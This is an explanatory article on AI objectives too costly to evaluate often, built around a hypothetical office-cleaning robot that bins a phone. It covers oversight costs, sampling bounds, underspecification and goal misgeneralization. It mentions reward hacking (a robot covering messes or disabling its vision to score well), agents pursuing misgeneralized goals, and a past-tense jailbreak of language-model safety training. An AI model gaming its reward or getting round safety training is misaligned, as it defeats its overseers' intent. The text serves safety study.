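# Objectives too costly to evaluate often, and the accidents they cause in robots that meet unanticipated objects

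## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system's objective?

Most current AI systems acquire their behaviour through training rather than from written instructions for every situation. Engineers choose an objective, which is a measure of how good a result is, and a learning program adjusts the system until its results score well. This requires a way to score the results. In a board game, scoring is easy because the rules determine who won. For many useful tasks, a person may need hours to judge one result properly, the judgement may come too late, or nobody may be able to judge the result at all. A system trained for such a task learns from few careful judgements and many rough ones, and must extrapolate to everything else.

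The standard illustration comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out five practical research problems. It describes a hypothetical robot that cleans up messes in an office with ordinary cleaning tools. The robot finds stray candy wrappers and cellphones on the floor. It should throw out things that probably belong to nobody and put aside things that might belong to someone. Throwing out either object would make the floor look tidier, but throwing out a phone would be an accident. The robot could ask the office workers whether they have lost anything, but only occasionally. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains that asking too often would be annoying.

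### The vocabulary of evaluation

In mathematics, to evaluate a function is to work out its value for one input. An objective is "too expensive to evaluate" when working out its value takes too much time or effort. The input is a single case, such as one cleaned room and everything that happened to its contents, and the output is a judgment of how well the robot did. Amodei and colleagues suggest making this judgment by asking how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail.

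The *true objective* is what the people concerned want from the system, as determined by a careful and fully informed evaluation. A *full evaluation* is a judgement of one case against that standard. For example, a person carries out a full evaluation by inspecting the room in detail, looking in the bin and finding the phone, rather than by glancing round the room and feeling pleased.

The robot learns by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and reward. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, such as cleaning a room once. The *reward* is a number that scores how well the robot did. The *policy* is the rule that determines what the robot does in each situation, such as whether it picks an object up, wipes around it or puts it on a desk. The learning program changes the policy to increase the reward. If two ways of cleaning a room earn the same reward, training won't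 favor the one the robot's owners would prefer.

Designers can't spend a few hours evaluating every practice room, so they use a *proxy*, a quicker substitute for a full evaluation. Amodei and colleagues give two examples: whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, and whether there is any visible dirt on the floor. Suppose a room contains thirty wrappers and one phone. One policy bins all thirty-one objects. Another bins the wrappers and carries the phone to the nearest desk. Both get the same score under the proxy "no visible dirt", but the first scores much lower under a full evaluation. If the walk to the desk takes time, and the robot gets more reward for finishing sooner, training on the proxy will favour binning the phone.

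A *labelled case* is an episode or object for which the system received the result of a full evaluation, such as a phone that somebody marked as one to keep. Engineers can use labelled cases to train a *reward model*, a learned program that predicts the evaluation another case would receive. The system may also be able to request a person's judgement. This request is a *query*, and the time and patience it uses up are the *query cost*. Amodei and colleagues framed this arrangement as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but its performance on all of them counts.

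### During training, before release and in use

People can compare a system's behaviour with the true objective while it is learning, during testing before release, and once it is in use. A missing evaluation has different consequences at each stage.

During training, each evaluation is used to update the policy. If nobody checks what a cleaning robot put in the bin, its policy is trained on the proxy alone, and the resulting behavior persists in every room it cleans afterward. Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observes that rewards usually convey how much of its task a robot completed and much less about whether its actions were safe, so a successful episode can conceal damage. Ideally a person would comment on every action, but that would take too much time. The same gap exists outside robotics. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),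 the mathematical objectives used to train general-purpose AI models often capture only part of what developers intend. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word of a text when its developers want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers.

Evaluations in tests before release help people decide whether to release the system. Testers have fewer rooms to look at than trainers do, so they can examine each more closely. But if none of the test rooms contains a phone, a robot that throws phones away gets the same score as one that does not, and the people deciding whether to release it get no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that tests cannot anticipate every failure because the possible uses are so diverse. It gives the example of language models whose safety training researchers could bypass by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

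Once the robot is in use, an evaluation can still stop or correct an action, as when someone calls out that the phone is theirs. Without that evaluation, the phone goes into the bin and the bin is emptied. The owner's complaint the next morning can become a labelled case for the future, but it doesn't recover the phone. Amodei and colleagues point out that developers probably have plenty of labelled data at training time and little or none when the system meets a different environment. They also contrast systems that only make recommendations to a person, such as speech systems, with systems that control things directly and can do harm that people cannot always correct. The robot with the rubbish bin belongs to the second group, though the harm it can do is modest. Repairs are also harder after deployment because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, they disrupt the operations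 that depend on the system.

A gap at one of these moments matters less if people cover it at another. For example, a tester who thinks of dropping a phone on the floor will catch what training missed, but the gap remains for objects nobody thought of.

An *unanticipated object* is a new kind of object, or a familiar object in a new situation, that neither the designers nor the labelled cases covered. In Sodhani's example of a new kind of object, an employee brings a small plant to the office, and the robot, which has never encountered a plant, mistakes it for garbage and throws it out. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, the robot tries to wash an office pet with soap. Familiar objects in new situations are easier to overlook. For example, someone may have written a telephone number on a candy wrapper, or a phone may have slipped off a desk into a wastebasket where everything else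 is rubbish. The robot may have excellent labels for wrappers on floors and phones on desks but none that show what to do in these two cases.

Whether an object is unanticipated therefore depends on the history of the particular system and has little to do with how rare the object is. A phone can be unanticipated even though phones are common in offices. If the designers wrote a rule against discarding electronics, they covered the phone even though no labelled case contained one. An unanticipated object also need not look odd to the system. Amodei and colleagues describe speech systems trained on clean recordings that do very badly on noisy speech and are often highly confident in their mistakes.

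### Three origins of accidents

Amodei and colleagues define an *accident* as a case where a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. This excludes deliberate misuse. They sort accidents into three types by where things went wrong.

One cause of accidents is a wrong objective. The designer writes down a reward that leads to harm when the system maximises it, even with perfect learning and unlimited data. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no messes can earn that reward by shutting off its vision or covering the messes with something opaque. An objective can also be wrong because it leaves something out. If a robot is rewarded only for clearing a room quickly, keeping a vase intact adds nothing to its reward.

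Another cause of accidents is a correct objective that is too costly to evaluate often. The designer knows the right result or can find it out, for example by asking a person, but can't practically do so for every case. The system has to extrapolate from a limited sample, and it causes harm when it does so badly. The wrapper and the phone are the paper's example. The office workers know which things on the floor are theirs and would say so if asked, but nobody asked them about this phone.

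The last source of accidents is a faulty learning process. The objective is right, and the system would behave well if its beliefs were accurate, but it learned from too little data or badly chosen data, its model was too simple, or it did damage while exploring. For example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but if it tries putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet, it will receive a heavy, accurate penalty only after the damage is done.

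One practical way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would have prevented the accident. Scoring more rooms by the same faulty reward would not stop the robot from covering up its messes; the designers have to change the reward. More full evaluations, or better-chosen ones, would have helped in the phone case. In the mop case, the designers need to limit what the robot may try, however good the scoring is.

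In practice the origins overlap, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledge. Relying on easily evaluated approximations makes the other problems worse, because a thorough evaluation might penalise the broken vase or detect the covered mess when the approximation does neither. The point can be taken further than they take it, since a robot trained on "no visible dirt" is learning a wrong objective even though its designers could have described the right one. The two origins then differ in what the designers knew and had the resources to evaluate, but the robot's behaviour may be identical. The likely result is *overoptimisation*, in which training keeps raising the proxy while the true objective falls.

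Frequent human evaluation is also difficult when the fault is in the learning process. An obvious safeguard is to have a person approve risky experiments, but Amodei and colleagues note that the robot may need to run too many of them, or run them too fast, for anyone to judge.

So an investigator can't tell from a phone in the bin alone why the robot threw it away. The reward may have counted only bare floor. Evaluators may have inspected a few rooms in detail, none of which contained a phone. Or the robot may have learned to clean in a factory where workers kept their phones in lockers, and then moved to an office. The investigator would need the training records to determine the cause, and might find that all three explanations were true.

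### "Scalable oversight", then and now

Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" ("scalable supervision" in their paper's abstract) for the problem of getting a system to behave well when access to the true objective is limited. They had in mind an evaluator who would get the answer right given a few hours, but who is short of time.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since changed. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2016 paper for the phrase but defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Under this definition, an evaluator could spend all week on a single answer and still not know whether it was right. This is now the more common meaning, and some papers use the phrase for a remedy instead of a problem. *Scaling Laws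 For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) defines it as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes it as the use of some AI systems to oversee others. Telling a phone from a candy wrapper takes no expertise, but a reader who comes to the cleaning robot from this later literature can easily think that expertise is the difficulty.

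The older difficulty remains. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compare the 2016 and 2022 definitions. They argue that the volume of code and experiments AI systems now produce threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand, and they know of no literature on extending *human* oversight to such quantities. They found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code and receiving fewer human review comments per line. Comments per line measure attention only indirectly, since a reviewer can read closely without commenting, but the pattern fits their argument that reviewers have too many changes to judge, even though they could judge any one of them given enough time.

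## Why can the objective not be checked on every case?

Checking the objective on every case would mean following the cleaning robot from room to room and inspecting everything it did. Some obstacles only make this difficult, and a developer with more money or a more patient household could overcome them, but others can make it impossible.

### Obstacles that make evaluation costly

The main obstacle is usually the evaluator's time. Suppose a robot trains for 100,000 episodes, cleaning one room in each, and a person spends two hours inspecting each result. The inspections would take 200,000 hours, or 100 person-years at about 2,000 working hours a year. A ten-second glance at each room would take about 278 hours in total, or seven weeks of full-time work for one person. The glance is 720 times faster, but ten seconds isn't long enough to look through the bin.

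The developer can't reuse one set of inspections for every robot. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay on training systems with human judgements, contrasts this with image classification, where one set of labelled pictures can train many models. Judgements of what a system did apply mainly to that system, and people have to supply new ones as training changes its behaviour. If an early version of the robot left phones where they lay, the developer learns little from inspecting its rooms about a later version that has started picking them up.

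Some judgements need expertise. A robot tidying a workshop might bin a bent strip of metal that only a clock repairer would recognise as a spring. The developer can pay a clock repairer to check, but experienced people make mistakes too. In an experiment for *Q-OIL* (2026), a method for training robots from human corrections, eight people familiar with operating robots remotely supervised a simulated one and took over when they thought it necessary. The researchers estimated how well the task could go after each human action and after the robot's own, and the human action was better in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. People would probably do better at sorting litter, because recognising a phone is easier than steering an arm through an interface, but a developer still can't assume that every human judgement is a correct label.

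Each question interrupts the person who answers it. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied systems that observe a reward only if they accept a penalty, called a query cost, so the system must optimise how many questions it asks. They note that keeping a person on call is itself costly, and suggest that the query cost could depend on the situation. For example, a question about a wrapper disrupts the owner much more during a job interview than while the kettle boils.

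Thorough inspection can also invade people's privacy. To judge whether a sheet of paper is rubbish, somebody may have to read it, and it may be a payslip or a letter from a clinic. A family might accept a robot in the bedroom but not an inspector watching the video. The developer can reduce the intrusion by asking the family to judge instead. If the family refuses too, the developer cannot fully evaluate that room.

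Late feedback makes training harder, but it can make prevention impossible. Suppose the robot throws away a phone on Monday and its owner misses it on Thursday. By then the robot may have cleaned forty more rooms with the same policy, and the trash is gone. Silence is also hard to interpret. An owner who hasn't complained may not have noticed yet, and a guest who thinks she lost an earring on the train will never complain to the household.

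### Obstacles that extra money may not remove

A robot can act faster than a person can answer. If its arm brushes a glass off a shelf, the glass breaks before anyone can object. Krueger and colleagues point out that a person can't supply immediate rewards to a system that acts on a much shorter timescale than the person does. Designers can build in a pause before some actions, such as dropping an object into a bin, but this takes time, and it can't stop a glass that is already falling.

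Sometimes nobody present knows the relevant fact. Suppose the robot finds a phone under the sofa after a party. Everyone in the room agrees that it is a working phone, but nobody knows whose it is. Looking at the floor for two more hours won't help, because the information isn't in the room. The hosts can call their guests, which takes some effort. If the robot finds an old key that nobody recognises, there may be no one to call.

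Other harm can be seen only after it is done. Suppose a robot wipes an old table with a cleaning fluid, and the varnish turns cloudy the next morning. Before the wipe, an inspector could only have predicted the result. An expert on varnish might have predicted it well, but if nobody knew how that varnish would react, nobody could have evaluated the wipe in time to save the table.

### How much a clean sample can prove

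Since developers can't inspect every room, they inspect a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose the robot causes harm in a fraction *p* of rooms, and an inspector checks *n* rooms independently. The chance of finding no harm in any of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if *n* independent checks find no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

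*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the exact bounds for 20 and 50 clean trials. The table extends the calculation and adds the time needed if each check is a two-hour inspection.

| Clean checks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Inspection time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 40 hours |
| 50 | 5.8% | 100 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 600 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6,000 hours, or 3 person-years |
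| 30,000 | 0.01% | 60,000 hours, or 30 person-years |

Showing that the accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks without an accident. That standard is reasonable for a household. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a robot that cleans ten rooms a day would have an accident about once every three years, and a company with 10,000 such robots would have about ten accidents a day.

A single failure in the sample raises the number of checks needed for the same bound to about 47,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying trained policies, applies the calculation to a looser standard, where about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. The number of episodes needed rises rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted one.

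These figures also assume that the checks are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Thirty thousand inspections in one tidy office building therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent inspections.

The sample also has to resemble the rooms where the robot will work, and even a large one may contain very few of the objects that matter. Suppose one room in 5,000 has a phone on the floor. A sample of 30,000 rooms would contain about six phones. If the robot handled all six correctly, the developer could claim a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 rooms. But six correct results only give an upper bound of 39% on the error rate for phones, so the robot might still throw away more than one phone in three. The sample gives no bound for objects that never appeared in it.

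Actual robot evaluations are far smaller. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) is designed for a budget of 100 trials on a physical robot because each trial can take a long time. Even if a robot succeeds in all of 100 independent trials, its failure rate could still be 3%. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 reported how many trials their success rates were based on.

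### What practice and supervision cost today

One way to save human time is *reset-free practice*, in which a robot repeats its tasks without a person putting the objects back after every attempt. To measure what such practice still requires, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a small robot arm that moves a cube from a table to a tray and back, so that each task sets up the other. For every attempt they logged the time, any human help, and the distance the joints travelled (a stand-in for wear).

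Over five sessions in October 2026, totaling 51 minutes of robot time, the arm succeeded in 58 of 79 valid attempts. People intervened 11 times, or about once every five minutes, including help with session setup. Under a rule of requesting help only when the cube was out of reach, each success took 50 seconds of robot time, 2.3 seconds of human time and 7,690 degrees of joint travel, or about 21 full turns summed over all the joints.

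Telrandhe and Sharma also tried a rule that called for help after two failures in a row. Each success then took 57 seconds of robot time, 8,326 degrees of joint travel and 10.4 seconds of human time. People spent most of that human time dealing with cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, including 130 seconds on one repair, so the rule itself explains little of the increase in human time. There were too few sessions to show a statistically significant difference in success rates. Under both rules, the robot spent about a quarter of its time returning to its starting position and waiting for the camera program to locate the cube.

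These demands are small, but the task had one cube, one tray and an unambiguous result. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task closer to the office cleaner's, in which a two-armed robot on wheels learned to sweep litter into a bag with a broom and dustpan. Thirty minutes of practice raised its success rate from 45% to 90%, measured over 20 trials. One trained operator supervised all the training runs and took over when failure was imminent but still avoidable. Across the paper's tasks, the operator controlled roughly 15–20% of the steps early in training and 0–3% near the end.

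Those percentages understate the human effort, because an operator who must intervene just before a failure has to watch the whole run. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes this constant vigilance as a bottleneck, since fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely people can train robots this way.

Supervision also takes skill. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator is supposed to complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes. Later, if the arm should be moving towards a rubbish bin but moves in an unrelated direction, the operator should leave it alone until the attempt times out. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. The researchers concede that people can't follow this procedure strictly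 in practice.

Software can take over part of this work. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect when a practicing robot was not making progress and steer it back. The model reduced human interventions by 57% compared with leading methods that rely on human corrections.

Robots still need human time after training. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) modelled the work that delivery robots create for hospital staff, such as loading, receiving and cleaning. On a normalised daily scale, this work rose from about 29 minutes with one robot to 96–100 minutes with four. Every robot fleet in the comparison also made more late deliveries than human staff working without robots. The model covers one kind of hospital work, and loading a robot is different from judging its results, but both take staff time from the same working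 day.

Testing before release also takes many hours of human work. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, report that a thorough comparison of one robot model, OpenVLA, with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and more than 100 hours of human labour. Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEvals*, measured four hours of human work per 100 trials when people reset the scene and graded the results. Both figures work out to roughly 2.4 minutes per trial. At that rate, 30,000 trials would take 1,200 hours of human work, and each trial would establish only whether the robot had done something like opening a drawer or putting a marker in a cup. According to *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), many real-robot benchmarks still need someone to arrange the objects before each trial, and rigorous protocols still use human raters.

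### Simulators and automatic checks

Checking the physical parts of the objective already takes less human work than it used to, and machines will probably soon do nearly all of it. Zhou and colleagues built a test station that resets the scene and grades the result by itself. It ran about 500 trials in 24 hours and needed a person three times. The system that Sandhu and colleagues built cut human work from four hours to five minutes per 100 trials. At that rate, the 30,000 trials would need 25 hours of human attention.

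The savings depend on what the automatic check can detect. Even for the cube and tray, Telrandhe and Sharma had to correct their detector three times, because a cube resting in the tray could appear to be outside it, a cube in mid-air could appear to be inside it, and the arm hid the tray at the moment of release.

Sandhu and colleagues used a general AI model as the grader. It agreed with human graders on 90.7% of judgements, but only two-thirds of the steps it marked as completed really were. The published rates imply that it passed about one in ten of the steps the robot had failed. Human corrections didn't change the ranking of the five policies, so the grader was good enough to compare them. If it missed failures at random, a developer who wanted to bound a failure rate could compensate with about a tenth more checks. But it tended to miss them when something hid an object, as wrappers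 in a bin can hide a phone, or when depth and contact were hard to see. More checks of the same kind don't reveal failures that the grader consistently misses.

Simulators can count collisions and measure cleaning time over huge numbers of episodes, but Zhou and colleagues explain that contact and friction are hard to simulate accurately, and that cloth and liquids are especially difficult. They also explain that a simulator can rank policies differently from tests on real robots. A cleaning robot spends much of its time with cloths and spills, so its developers would still need physical tests.

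Better physics or a sharper camera would not show whether someone wanted to keep an object. *ROBOGATE* (2026) sets five thresholds that a robot policy must meet before deployment, covering successful grasps, speed, collisions, drops and missed grasps. A robot that picked up a phone smoothly and lowered it into the bin could meet all five. In the sweeping task that Gong and colleagues designed, success meant getting all the target litter into the bag. The robot did not have to decide what counted as litter, because the researchers had done so in advance.

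Designers can mark each phone in a simulator as somebody's property, and the program can then check that mark in every episode with almost no extra computation. This helps with phones, but the method works only for objects the designers thought of and judged correctly. Physical tests have the same limit. Sandhu and colleagues' system generated 2,486 varied trials, but all of them drew on 32 objects from lists that people had prepared. More trials would improve the estimates for those 32 objects but would not cover others, such as a plant or a stray earring.

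A faster simulator reduces the share of episodes that can be checked for the parts of the objective that still need a person to evaluate them. A developer with 1,000 hours for two-hour inspections can fully evaluate 500 rooms. That is one episode in 200 if the robot trains on 100,000 episodes, but one in 20,000 if a faster simulator produces ten million.

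## How does rare checking lead to accidents with unanticipated objects?

A developer who can fully evaluate only a few hundred rooms gets a short list of labelled objects, most of them common. Suppose an office robot's list has 150 entries for candy wrappers and 50 for pieces of furniture, and the evaluator wanted the wrappers in the bin and the furniture left alone. The robot has to extend these labels to everything else it finds.

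### Two rules that fit the same labels

The rules "discard small loose things" and "discard things nobody wants" both give the right answer in all 200 cases on the list, because wrappers are small, loose and unwanted, and furniture is none of these. The rules give different answers for a phone on the floor, which is small and loose but wanted. The developer meant the second rule, but the labels support the first equally well.

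Testing won't distinguish the two rules if the test objects come from the same source as the training objects. If the developer sets aside another hundred wrappers and chairs for testing, both rules score 100%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many predictors that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data.

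*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a similar idea for goals, the *training-compatible goal set*. This set contains every reward function under which the trained system took the best available action in each training situation. For the robot, it includes a reward for removing small loose things and one for removing unwanted things.

Usually, more than two rules fit the labels. Suppose every wrapper on the list is small, loose, light, crumpled and unwanted, and none of the furniture has any of these five properties. A rule can require one or more of these properties, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 rules, and all 31 fit. A phone is small, loose and light, so a robot following any of the seven rules that use only those three properties would put it in the bin.

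A reward model can have the same fault, because it learns from the same labelled cases. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes three benchmark tasks in which rewards learned from people's preferences did not capture what caused a good result, and so did not produce the desired behaviour.

### How training settles on one rule

Training produces a single policy, which follows one of these rules, though nobody chose which one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute the outcome to random effects, such as a neural network's starting values, and to *inductive biases*, a model's tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others.

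In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect a system to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or brings more frequent rewards. These tendencies probably favour the small-and-loose rule. A camera image shows whether an object is small and loose, but whether anybody wants it can depend on facts outside the image, such as who dropped it.

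In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to look for the colour and not the shape, although its training had rewarded both equally.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with more than 1,000 agents. The agents differed only in their *random seed*, a number that determined each network's starting values and the mazes it trained on. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. A digital image represents yellow as red plus green, so an agent could learn to detect the yellow line through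 either colour. The researchers concluded that which colour an agent happened to use explained much of the difference. One agent in a batch of 512 behaved unlike all the others, strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line while still finding its way well.

The mazes are much simpler than an office, but D'Amour and colleagues found the same dependence on arbitrary choices in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Because the same model can score differently from one random seed to the next, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) considers how much extra evidence medical imaging researchers need before claiming that one model beats another. Similarly, a developer who retrains the cleaning robot can't assume that the new version will treat phones as the old one did, even if both score the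 same on wrappers.

### Why the robot may show no doubt

A robot that has learned the small-and-loose rule may bin the phone without any sign of uncertainty. A phone is clearly small and loose, so the system might give "discard" a confidence of 99%. That number reflects how clearly the phone fits the rule and doesn't include the chance that the rule is wrong.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known parable. The US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does remarkably well. Researchers discover that all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to detect brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a system that would notice that its training data has no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and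 ask about them. They add that neural networks are notoriously overconfident and don't identify such gaps by default.

Misplaced confidence can also prevent people from seeing mistakes they would have corrected. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a program that makes a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the data for human inspection. If office workers check only objects that the robot classifies with less than 90% confidence, they will never see the phone.

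The mistake does more harm when the robot is more skilled. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and lost little reward. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner efficiently and lost more and more reward. Similarly, a cleaning robot with a jammed wheel leaves the phone on the floor, while one that moves well picks it up and bins it.

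The agent kept following the bad partner even though it could observe its own negative rewards. A bad score corrects a policy only if the policy or the people training it respond to the score.

### How many phones disappear before anyone checks one

If the robot follows the small-and-loose rule, it keeps throwing away valuables, such as phones, until a full evaluation happens to include one. Suppose people evaluate a random 2% of the objects the robot handles, and 0.2% of the objects are valuables. The chance that a given object is both a valuable and evaluated is 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000. On average, the robot handles 25,000 objects before someone evaluates a valuable. About 50 of those objects are valuables, and the robot has thrown them all away. If the robot handles 50 objects a day, this takes 500 days.

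Suppose people evaluate a share *q* of harmful cases, with each case equally and independently likely to be evaluated. Let *m* be the average number of harmful cases up to and including the first evaluated one. The count always includes the first case. With probability 1 − *q*, nobody evaluates that case, and an average of *m* more follow. So *m* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/*q*. On average, 1/*q* harmful cases occur for each one that people evaluate.

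| Share of valuables evaluated (*q*) | Average number binned by the first evaluation | Average wait, at one valuable every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 2,000 days |
| 2% | 50 | 500 days |
| 10% | 10 | 100 days |
| 50% | 2 | 20 days |
| 100% | 1 | 10 days |

The rarity of valuables affects the wait but not the number lost. If they were ten times rarer, the average wait at *q* = 2% would be 5,000 days, and the robot would still bin about 50. If a company instead ran 100 such robots at the original rarity and pooled their labels, the wait would fall to five days, but the robots would still bin about 50 valuables in total.

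Individual cases vary widely around the average. Half the time, someone evaluates at least one of the first 35 valuables. But there is a 13% chance that nobody evaluates any of the first 100, which the robot would take about 1,000 days to find.

Even an evaluator who checks every object will allow one loss if each check comes after the robot has binned the object. Shah and colleagues demonstrated a larger version of this problem with an agent that chopped down trees in a simulated world, where trees grew back faster if more were left standing. The agent received the correct reward at every step, but it became good at chopping before it learned to leave any trees, and in most runs it cleared them all. It then received almost no reward for a long period before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the loss was permanent.

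The 1/*q* result also assumes that one evaluated case is enough to correct the policy and the developer corrects it immediately. If the robot needs five labelled valuables to learn the right rule, the average number lost is 5/*q*, or 250 at the 2% rate.

The value of *q* for harmful cases can differ from the overall rate of checking. Suppose that, in addition to the random checks, 30% of phone owners trace their loss to the robot and complain. Then *q* for phones rises from 2% to about 31%, and the average loss falls to about three phones. Owners of lost earrings may never suspect the robot, so *q* for earrings could stay at 2%. That rate could be even lower if evaluators mostly inspect rooms that look dirty, because throwing away a valuable object leaves the floor clean. It would be higher if the robot could ask about objects it was unsure of.

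### How often does a new kind of object turn up?

The earlier calculation used a known rate of valuables. Developers can estimate how often a new kind of object will appear, even though they can't count objects that nobody has thought of. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Their method, the *Good–Turing estimate*, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of items seen.

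Suppose the robot has logged 1,000 objects of 62 kinds. Hundreds of them are wrappers and paper cups, but 20 kinds, such as a chess piece and a hearing-aid battery, have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next object will be a new kind is 20/1,000, or 2%, so at 50 objects a day the robot would meet about one new kind a day.

In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain why the method works. If an object's kind doesn't appear among the other 999 objects in the log, that object would have been new to a robot that had seen only the others. The fraction of objects in the log that meet this condition is the Good–Turing estimate, because they are the objects whose kind appears only once.

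The estimate is fairly accurate if each object is an independent draw from a source that doesn't change. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that its average error is then at most 1/*n* for *n* items, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 objects. Its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/*n* for large samples, so the typical error here is up to 2.5 percentage points. Their more detailed formula gives a smaller typical error for this log, about 0.6 percentage points if ten kinds appeared exactly twice.

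The developer should also apply the estimate to the labelled objects alone. If people evaluated 2% of the 1,000 objects, they labelled 20. Suppose six of those were each the only labelled example of its kind. The estimated chance that the next object belongs to an unlabelled kind is then 6/20, or 30%. A sample of 20 is too small for a precise figure, but the robot clearly meets unlabelled kinds far more often than kinds it has never handled.

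#### The long tail of household objects

New kinds of object keep turning up if a home contains a few common kinds and many rare ones, a pattern statisticians call a *long tail*. The most direct evidence comes from cameras worn on babies' heads. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* describes an analysis of what infants aged 8 to 10 months saw during 147 mealtimes. A very few kinds of object were present almost all the time, and most kinds were very rare. These images record how often objects appeared in real homes, although mealtimes differ from office floors.

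Collections made for computer models give weaker support. *IL3D* (2025), a dataset of indoor layouts, has over 4,000 objects in its largest category, and the numbers in other categories fall towards zero. The paper interprets this as a reflection of the real world, though the counts also depend on which objects the dataset includes. *IMPRINT* (2026), a benchmark for robots that search homes for objects, has 559 categories, and 41.68% of them match nothing in two standard lists of object names, LVIS and COCO. The benchmark was designed to include rare objects, so the figure can't show how common such objects are, but it does show that standard lists leave out many things a household robot could meet.

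#### When the estimate fails

Objects in homes often arrive in groups. After a party, the robot might pick up forty bottle caps, thirty paper plates and twenty-five napkins. No kind appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next object is a new kind is zero, even though the robot has learned almost nothing about what it will find on Monday.

Pananjady and colleagues analyse this problem with a "sticky" sequence, in which each item is usually the same kind as the one before. In an example with a very large number of equally common kinds, the true chance that a fresh, independent draw is of a kind not yet in the log is at least 75% on average, while the Good–Turing estimate of that chance averages at most 25%. A longer log doesn't necessarily fix this if there are even more possible kinds. They correct for this by removing an item's neighbours from the log along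 with the item itself before checking whether its kind appears elsewhere.

The source can also change. A family has a baby, or a dentist rents the office next door, and small objects appear that could not have been in the earlier log. Taylor and colleagues consider it far too strong an assumption, in general, that later cases will resemble the training data, partly because people may respond to the system. For example, office workers who notice that the robot throws away small objects might start putting theirs on desks, but visitors wouldn't know to.

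The estimate covers new kinds of object, but some of them are harmless, such as a new brand of wrapper. It also misses familiar objects in new situations, such as a wrapper with a telephone number on it, which still counts as a wrapper.

### Frequency and coverage

Rare checking only partly explains why the robot bins the phone. The range of cases people check (*coverage*) matters as well as how often they check (*frequency*). A labelled case can separate two rules only if they give different answers for it, so both rules would still fit every label if people evaluated 20,000 more wrappers and chairs.

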